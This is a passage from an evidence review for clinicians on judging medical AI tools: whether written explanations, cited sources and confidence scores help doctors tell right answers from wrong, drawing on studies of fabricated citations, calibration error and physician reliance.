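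Good explanations can help specialists who are able to check them, though the benefit can be small and uneven. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists used an AI with and without explanations modelled on how dermatologists justify a diagnosis. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. According to the 2024 preprint, the gain did not correlate with experience.

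### Trust ratings and better decisions

Many researchers ask users whether they trust an explanation, which is easier than checking what they do with it. An earlier study of dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly raised trust in the system and confidence in the diagnosis. Its abstract doesn't report a gain in accuracy over an AI without explanations. A dermatologist who is more confident but no more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

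An agentic system can use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on an answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 with and without these tools and asked three physicians to compare the outputs on 315 cases. The physicians preferred the reasoning that used the tools in 84% of cases.

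In one example, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has had palpitations for an hour, and her pulse is 194. Without tools, the model identified a fast heart rhythm called supraventricular tachycardia and recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it first considered adenosine, then searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that advises against it, and recommended verapamil. A physician could check this by looking up the guideline.

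Yan and colleagues asked physicians to rank three outputs by how willing they would be to adopt them, and call this behavioural trust. The physicians made no clinical decisions. One of the ranking criteria was whether the output would persuade the physician to change her mind, so a persuasive tool would do well on it whether it was right or wrong. Physicians sometimes ranked a wrong answer from the agentic system first, and Yan and colleagues count these cases as over-reliance. That measure is also unreliable, because the physicians had to put one of the three outputs first even if all three were wrong.

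Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explain how visible reasoning could lead people to defer to a model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model look as if it thinks, and so as if it could make a judgment on the user's behalf. To defer to it, users must also believe that it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage asking models for reasons. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiment, and the conclusion goes too far. The radiologists in Spitzer's study did best with written reasoning, although we can't say how much the format contributed.

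*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what happens when users can't check an answer themselves. Its participants, 125 high school graduates, saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The table below includes the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which can be calculated from the other two columns because half the answers were wrong.

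| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That describes the one-sided argument fairly well but the full reasoning less well, since with the full reasoning people accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers only two points more often. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they state in their introduction that reasoning raised this share. In their results, the share was highest when people saw only the answer (47%) and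 lower with the full reasoning (42%). With about 200 judgments per row, chance could explain much of the difference between 54% and 60%.

Arguments for and against an answer are still the most promising format for a user who can't check it, because only this format clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. However, people also accepted fewer right answers than with the one-sided argument. Palod and colleagues found that the two-sided format helped most when people thought they couldn't solve the problem, while the reasoning or its summary helped most when the problem was familiar. A cardiologist who asks about a rash is probably closer to the first group, despite her medical training.

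User ratings were a poor guide to these results. Palod's participants rated the full reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model got its answer, although the full reasoning tied for the best accuracy. Spitzer's radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, although the reasoning group was much more accurate than the group with the list.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a radiologist might reject a model's diagnosis but order a useful scan because of something in the model's reasoning. A trial that measured only the accuracy of her diagnosis would miss this benefit.

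### Judge first, then read

A clinician can't know in advance whether an explanation will inform her or merely persuade her. She can protect herself to some extent with three steps:

1. **Record a judgment.** Before looking at the tool's answer, she writes down her own diagnosis or plan. A few words are enough, and she should keep them out of the prompt.
2. **Read the advice.** She compares the tool's answer with her note, then reads as much of the explanation as she needs to understand any difference.
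3. **Look for a finding that would refute it.** She asks what would make this answer wrong or dangerous, and checks for that in the patient or the record.

Suppose a doctor sees the young woman with palpitations and writes "SVT, adenosine". The doctor then consults the model without tools, which also recommends adenosine. It is right about the heart rhythm and about adenosine being the standard drug, so if the doctor stopped after this second step, she would feel reassured. In the third step, she remembers that adenosine can narrow the airways, checks the patient's history for asthma and finds it. The model's written reasoning couldn't have warned her because it didn't mention asthma.

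The third step depends on her knowing what to look for. If she doesn't, she can ask the model for the findings that count against its answer, as in Palod's two-sided format, but the reply may have the same gap as the first answer. For questions about a drug, it is safer to check a reference work.

These steps combine ideas from several experiments, none of which tested all three together. The evidence for the first step is mixed. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge each image before or after seeing the AI's advice. Final accuracy was about the same either way for both lay people and physicians. For physicians, the estimated difference was two points, with a confidence interval from −9 to 5.

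They did find more deference when the advice came first. Among physicians with LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resilience, but the evidence is thin. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Low skill can also look like deference on this measure, as described above.

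Other evidence favours early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used the model from the start did slightly better than those who answered before consulting it. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up, even when the tool is right.

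### Time, and whether to force it

Reading an explanation takes longer than recording a few words. At about 240 words a minute, Spitzer's step-by-step reasoning would take about 47 seconds to read and the short answer 16, a difference of 31 seconds. Noting a first judgment might take another 15 seconds and looking for a refuting finding 15 more, so the full procedure adds about a minute to a simple question. That is nearly a tenth of the eleven-minute consultations at Penda Health. The procedure takes much longer if looking for the refuting finding requires a phone call or another test.

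Few clinicians could do this for every question, so they have to choose when to read the explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that tools give a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting findings, when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's. A clinician can follow the same rule with an ordinary chatbot by reading the full reasoning only if its answer differs from her note. If the two agree, she can skip the explanation but, judging by the adenosine case, should still look for a refuting finding, at least if a mistake could cause serious harm. If she had no opinion to write down, she is much like Xu's lay participants, and her time is better spent checking a source outside the model.

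A hospital could go further and hide the advice until the user has entered an answer. Zewe reports that it might be more effective to have users give a hypothesis first and then have the AI suggest other conditions to consider. Recording the user's answer first would also give the hospital the data to calculate RAIR and RSR. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used this order with 50 physicians, who answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsidered after advice from GPT-4.

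The risk is that people will reject good advice along with bad. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which interventions reduced over-reliance on LLM advice but failed to improve appropriate reliance. The invented example in the first section shows how this can happen. If a forced first answer raised clinician A's RSR from 0.30 to 0.60, it would save three correct diagnoses (0.30 × 10 cases). If it also lowered her RAIR from 0.80 to 0.70, she would lose three others (0.10 × 30 cases). She would have spent extra time without making any more correct diagnoses overall.

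Whether to require staff to answer first therefore depends on which mistake they usually make. At Penda, the officers' main problem was ignoring good advice, and requiring them to commit to a plan before every alert could make it worse. The case for requiring a first answer is stronger where staff accept nearly everything the tool suggests and its errors are serious. A milder option is to prompt users without blocking them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one such prompt with 72 physicians.

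## Checking the sources an answer cites

A clinician who can't judge an answer from her own knowledge can open its sources and compare the answer with text the model didn't write. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said that checking the references gave them a sense of security. Whether that security is justified depends on what they check, because a real and reputable source may not support the sentence that cites it.

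### How a tool attaches a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, the tool searches a collection of documents before the model writes its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe how this works in CORA, a tool they built for dermatology questions:

1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three smaller ones.
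2. The software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 50 passages whose own lists are most similar.
3. The language model judges whether these passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a new query to fill the gap, for up to three rounds of searching.
4. Another program ranks the passages again and keeps the best ten.
5. A second language model receives the question and the ten numbered passages. Its instructions are to answer only from the passages and to list the numbers of those it used.

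The search in the second step favours passages on the same topic as the question. A passage with the claim that trimethoprim is safe with methotrexate and one with the claim that it is dangerous would both rank highly, since they are about the same two drugs. In the last step, the model can list a passage it didn't use.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, decides whether to cite. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activity from one run into the other to find out which parts of the model affected the citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. It could also run separately from the process that produced the answer,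 so a model might recall an answer from its training and then cite a document that mentions the right name. A larger model with a complicated clinical question may behave differently.

van Dort and Heuss call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce it. As with written reasoning, a doctor can use an unfaithful citation for a single decision, as long as it is correct.

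### Five checks, in order

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Splitting these further helps, because a source can be off topic, about the wrong patients or out of date, and each fault needs a different check.

Suppose the doctor whose patient has flank pain and an eGFR of 38 reads "nitrofurantoin can be used at this level of kidney function", followed by a citation. She can check it in this order:

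1. Does the source exist? She follows the link, or searches PubMed for the title and authors if the link fails.
2. Is it about her question? The title and abstract usually settle this. A trial of drugs to prevent repeated bladder infections wouldn't help her treat this one.
3. Does it support the sentence? She finds the relevant passage and compares the drug, the dose and any conditions. Suppose it says that doctors can use short courses with caution at an eGFR of 30 to 44, for bladder infections that resist other drugs. The source then supports only part of the sentence, because the tool left out the conditions.
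4. Does it apply to her patient? The passage is about bladder infections, and this patient's infection has probably reached the kidney. The citation fails here even if the tool had copied the passage perfectly.
5. Is it current? She looks at the date and checks whether a newer version has replaced it.

The first two checks often take seconds, and if the source fails either, she can skip the rest. The claim may still be true, but she needs another source for it.

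The fourth check includes whether the answer suits the country where it will be used. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and the United States, ran the same searches on OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for clinicians. Answers to searches from the United States agreed better with guidelines on management. The clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the study, so this is weak evidence, but a doctor in Nairobi has good reason to check whether a recommendation fits local drug supplies and resistance.

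Knowing what the tool searches helps with the fifth check. A tool that searches a fixed collection can't cite anything newer than the latest document in it, and CORA's case reports stop in 2024.

Several citations for one claim may also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give too much weight to multiple papers from the same trial, treating each as independent. A doctor who sees three supporting papers can check whether their abstracts name the same trial.

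### How often the source exists

The risk of an invented source depends on the tool and on how much the user asks for. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders ran 350 queries about orthopaedic recommendations and received 2,736 references, of which 7% were invented. Only 49% were correct in every detail, and 37% had the wrong PubMed number. So when a PubMed number leads to an unrelated paper, the reference is often real but has the wrong number.

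*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested a narrower field, neurocritical care, and found worse results. GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok 50%. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, journals and page numbers, and readers couldn't distinguish them from real ones without searching a database.

Short lists of references seem less likely to include invented ones. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology when users asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the 11th item and nine of them on one emerging topic.

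Tools built around a medical search, such as OpenEvidence, do much better. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only five of ChatGPT-4o's 33. ChatGPT-4o mostly named guidelines without enough detail for reviewers to find them.

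A cited paper can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited citations from three models on biomedical research questions and found that nearly all of the cited papers existed. Two models, one of them also among the three audited, then checked the titles and abstracts of those real papers. One judged that 11% didn't support the claim, and the other judged that 16% didn't. A cited paper may also contain fabricated references, which a doctor would discover only by following them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of papers from the first seven weeks of the year.

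### How often the source supports the sentence

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a method that compares each statement with its cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that the sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The failure rates for whole responses are so high partly because a single unsupported statement fails the response. If 30% of statements lack support and the failures are independent, only about 17% of responses with five statements will pass (0.7⁵).

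Those models are old now, but the problem remains in a product that many patients and clinicians see every day. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews at the top of the results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. The 56.7% is approximate because the researchers used software to judge support and corrected for its errors with a sample of only 100 hand-checked statements.

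They also found that the accuracy of an overview was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page for it, or accurately repeat an unreliable page. The overviews linked to commercial health sites more often, and to academic and government sites less often, than Google's ordinary results did. Checking whether a source supports an answer is therefore most useful when the source is trustworthy.

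Some developers try to make the third check easier by having the model quote the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. Another model then judged whether the quotation alone supported every point of the claim.

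| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

The last column shows the share of claims supported after Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for quotations that covered the whole claim. For Claude Opus 5, that share rose from 37% to 85%, so the guideline did support most of the claims first counted as unsupported, but the model had quoted too little of it. A doctor who finds a quotation that covers only half a claim should read the surrounding text before rejecting the claim. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines and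 the models could usually find the answer there.

### OpenEvidence and what physicians' ratings miss

OpenEvidence reports that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations. Lotan's test established that OpenEvidence's references are real, but according to the abstract, the study didn't assess whether they support the tool's clinical claims. No published independent study appears to have measured that.

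The largest comparison so far, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), measured the preferences of 149 US physicians. They compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which tool had written them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, including accuracy and ease of verification. Its lead was largest for source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 39 percentage points.

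In the main analysis, however, the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they must have judged source quality from how the text described its evidence. Results were similar for a second group that saw the citations, but nobody had to open a source and compare it with the answer. Physicians also hardly agreed about which answers were easier to verify (a kappa of 9%, where 0 is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey.

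Physicians can be satisfied with a model's answers even when many of the references are made up. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) studied 50 real clinical dilemmas brought by five physicians at an Israeli hospital. The physicians put the first 25 to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence themselves. For the other 25, they rated answers from the same models and one written by a human researcher, without knowing which was which. Their median satisfaction with the models was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

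The researchers looked up 1,344 of the models' references and found that 78% existed. The nonexistent ones came mostly from o1, which invented 65% of its references, while OpenEvidence invented none. Yet physicians were about equally satisfied with both models. Across all the models' answers, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality and relevance of the citations. Most ratings were close to 4, and with so little variation any correlation would be hard to detect, so the comparison between o1 and OpenEvidence is the stronger evidence.

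MedINT's *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a press release about the study, goes further, claiming that satisfaction "did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness". But the paper states that it did not evaluate clinical accuracy. MedINT took part in the research and sells a platform that helps clinicians verify sources, so it benefits from the stronger claim. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a hospital can't use satisfaction scores to find out whether a tool's references exist.

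### What physicians did with CORA's sources

Chanda and colleagues measured decisions rather than satisfaction. They recruited 46 physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, and gave each 16 exam-style multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

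The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge each passage by its content, not its publisher. They also told physicians to judge whether a passage supported CORA's answer separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The table divides the decisions by who was right at the start. Chanda and colleagues report the totals and the second and third rows. The other two rows follow by subtraction.

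| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) comes from the third row and relative self-reliance (RSR) from the second:

**RAIR** = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

**RSR** = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Physicians took about two thirds of their chances to correct a wrong answer, and rejected about two thirds of the wrong advice they received when their own answer was right. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (473 + 171), or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher if they had accepted all of its answers.

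The paper reports that 23 right answers became wrong, but bad advice accounts for only 17 of them (48 − 31). In the other six, which are in the first row, the physician and CORA had the same right answer, and the physician then changed hers. The paper doesn't explain why. She may have clicked the wrong option, or a passage may have made her doubt her answer.

In the last row, where the physician and CORA were both wrong, the sources never led the physician to the right answer. The passages may not have contained it. Physicians may also have read them only to decide whether to accept CORA's answer, since their task was to rate it.

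Their ratings had a strong relationship with what they did next:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, CORA right: switched (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| First right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support were more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice. But when CORA was wrong, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support and in 2 of 25 when they saw none.

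CORA was right more often when physicians judged at least one of its sources supportive. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, they judged 60.6% of the individual sources supportive, and 80.2% of the questions had at least one supportive source. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with such a source and 65.8% of those without. The result for Google's overviews was different, perhaps because CORA searched only guidelines and a textbook for these questions, while Google draws on the whole web. Perceived support was still far from a reliable sign that CORA was right. Physicians saw support in about 81% of the decisions where CORA was right and in half of those where it was wrong (46 of 92). These last figures are worked back from the paper's percentages.

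The figures of 34.8% and 92.0% come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Their confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but its size is very uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician who already doubted her first answer may have been readier both to see the source as supporting CORA's answer and to switch to that answer. In that case, her rating partly reflects her doubt, and the source persuaded her less than a reader would infer from the table.

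No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so nobody knows whether the same wrong answers would have persuaded fewer physicians without them. Some of the gain in accuracy could also have come from physicians looking at the question a second time. The study included only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, which was 45.5% of the original set, but clinicians would also ask it questions that its collection can't answer. The study is a preprint, covers one specialty, and uses exam questions, which come with the relevant facts already selected.

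### Why a relevant source can protect a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct, and that physicians didn't reliably notice when that evidence was missing. In an invented example, a pregnant woman has severe acne. Her doctor chooses a treatment that is suitable in pregnancy, then reads that the tool recommends doxycycline. The cited guideline passage correctly says that doxycycline works for moderate to severe acne, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid the drug.

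If the tool had cited nothing, the doctor might have suspected that it made up the recommendation. The cited guideline removes that suspicion, and she may feel that she has checked the answer, though she has only checked that doxycycline treats acne. Her own choice has no citation, so it can look weaker.

The way tools select citations adds to the problem. CORA's model lists the passages it used for its answer, so the reader may never see a passage that supports a different answer. This resembles the one-sided arguments in Palod's experiment, which made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly chosen citations raised lay people's stated trust in an answer.

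They propose that tools warn the user when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require a check before the user changes an answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits an answer into single facts and links each one to a passage, which should make the third check quicker. The paper cites a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when they were presented this way. CORA's results are a reason to test whether clinicians would also trust wrong recommendations more.

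Even with such help, few clinicians could check everything. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers needed 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the models' answers. The Google overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average. A doctor with two minutes can start by checking the sentence she is about to act on, usually the one naming the drug or test.

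The check matters most when a source is about to change a clinician's mind, because that is when CORA's users gave up correct answers. Before she switches, she can search the same guideline for her original answer. In the acne case, she would look up treatment in pregnancy and probably find the warning about doxycycline.

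## Reading a confidence signal

Few clinicians have time to check every source, so a signal that marked doubtful answers would save them a lot of work. Some tools display one as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or a coloured light. With an ordinary chatbot, the clinician can ask for a confidence estimate.

### Where the signal comes from

Suppose a doctor asks whether her patient can take trimethoprim with methotrexate, and the model answers no. The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. The model generates that number, such as 90, by the same next-token process as the rest of its text. It doesn't look up how often it was right about similar questions.

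Software with access to the model's calculations can instead read the probability of the token "No", but many products don't reveal these probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two methods on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Token probabilities scored better than stated confidence for every model, but only slightly for the best one, GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). The method suits answers of one word or letter. In a full sentence, a low probability may only mean that the model could have written "epinephrine" instead of "adrenaline".

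A third method is to run the question many times and count how often the answer is no. A fourth is to give the question or the finished answer to other models. A developer can also set a cut-off on any of these signals so that the tool abstains (declines to answer) when the signal is too low.

### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove correct. Of all the answers it gives at 90%, nine in ten should be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

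**Expected calibration error** = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented tool that has answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points | 0.6 × 10 = 6 points |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 points |

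The error is 8 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a gap adds to the error whether the tool's confidence was too high, as in the first group, or too low, as in the second.

The signal hardly helps a doctor choose which answers to check, even though its error of 8 points sounds tolerable. Answers marked 90% are right only five percentage points more often than answers marked 70%. If she checks all 40 answers marked 70%, she finds 10 of the 22 wrong answers, compared with about nine if she picked 40 answers at random.

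Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This tool's AUC is 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Better calibration wouldn't fix this. If the developer relabelled the two groups as 80% and 75%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the doctor would still find 10 errors in 40 checks. Conversely, a tool that gave 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one would have a very high calibration error of 42 points but a perfect AUC of 1. A doctor who knew this could identify every error from the score alone. She needs calibration to decide whether a 90% score is safe enough to act on, and discrimination to decide which answers to check first.

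### Measurements on clinical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement of calibration. The researchers gave six models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and had each model rate its confidence after answering. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test of 94 quiz cases with ultrasound and other images. Both studies tested three of the same models.

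| Model | Exam questions: share right | Exam questions: calibration error | Ultrasound cases: share right | Ultrasound cases: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 6 points | 49% | 34 points |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 6 points | 67% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 13 points | 44% | 47 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error of the six models on the exam questions. On the ultrasound cases, its accuracy fell by 40 points, and its confidence evidently fell much less. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 83% while it got half the cases wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on another. A vendor's calibration figure from exam questions may be far too optimistic for the difficult cases doctors use the tool for.

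Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged across the six models, the error was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, the specialty closest to public health, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues didn't control for the difficulty of the questions, so the subject may not be the cause. They also write that an error of 10 points means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, but the error could instead come from too little confidence. A model that gives 85% confidence for every answer and is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of 10 points but is wrong only once in 20 answers.

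Fewer researchers have measured discrimination, and some confuse it with calibration. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports "poor self-calibration" for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 because the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. But a correlation measures discrimination, not calibration. ChatGPT-5 could be fairly well calibrated on exam questions without any such correlation if it stated about 90% confidence in every answer and was right about 90% of the time.

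In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, looked for fractures in children's wrist X-rays and gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o gave mostly high numbers when it answered that there was a fracture and low ones when it answered that there wasn't. Neither model's numbers added any information to its yes-or-no answers. A doctor who read "no fracture, confidence 10" from GPT-4o might think the model was very unsure, when the 10 probably meant a low chance of a fracture.

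Newer models still differ a lot in calibration. On cases of blistering disease in the mouth, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* found a calibration error of 25 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8 points for Gemini Pro 3, but nearly equal Brier scores of 0.104 and 0.109. The Brier score improves with accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so Claude must have been right more often, or its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. Comparing the two models on calibration error alone would miss this.

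Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but this may not help with the hardest cases. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two small models that answer questions about medical images. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, their stated confidence was still no help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Asking again, or asking another model

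Han and colleagues also ran each ultrasound case 20 times per model and tested whether agreement between the runs was a better signal. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, but it ignores how the other runs divide. With five runs, three answers of A and two of B score the same as three of A, one of B and one of C, although the second set is more scattered. A measure based on entropy, which ranges from 0 for maximum scatter to 1 for complete agreement, gives the first set 0.58 and the second 0.41.

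They then combined agreement with stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose answer A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 12 × 80 ÷ 20 = 48. If the other eight choose answer B at 90%, B scores 36. The highest score, here 48, becomes the confidence signal. The table gives the AUC of three signals.

| Model | Confidence stated in first answer | Share of runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
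| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Repetition made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence was nearly useless. For the other three models, the signals are too close to rank with only 94 cases. Han and colleagues recommend the combined score partly because it also improved calibration in most models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiplying two fractions gives a number no larger than either. The combined score therefore lowers the confidence of any overconfident model, whether or not the score picks out the right cases. Han and colleagues also devised and tested the score on the same 94 cases.

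One answer from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, and ten took almost 16 minutes, which is longer than a consultation at Penda Health. A company could cut the wait by running all ten at once, but it would still pay for ten answers.

Agreement between runs also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were very consistent, and Han and colleagues think its mistakes were consistent too. Taking the majority answer from 20 runs gave 68 right answers, compared with 70 from the first run alone.

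The reason to ask a different model is that it might not make the same mistake. In Bolla's experiment, pairs of models usually gave the same answer but different reasons for it, so agreement may be a sign that the answer is right, but it doesn't validate either explanation.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three models are each wrong about one question in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about once in 1,000 questions. But if all their errors come from the same source, such as an old dose that thousands of web pages still repeat, all three will be wrong once in ten. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the actual rate is probably between these figures, and a doctor can't tell where it falls for a given question.

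### A traffic light for physicians

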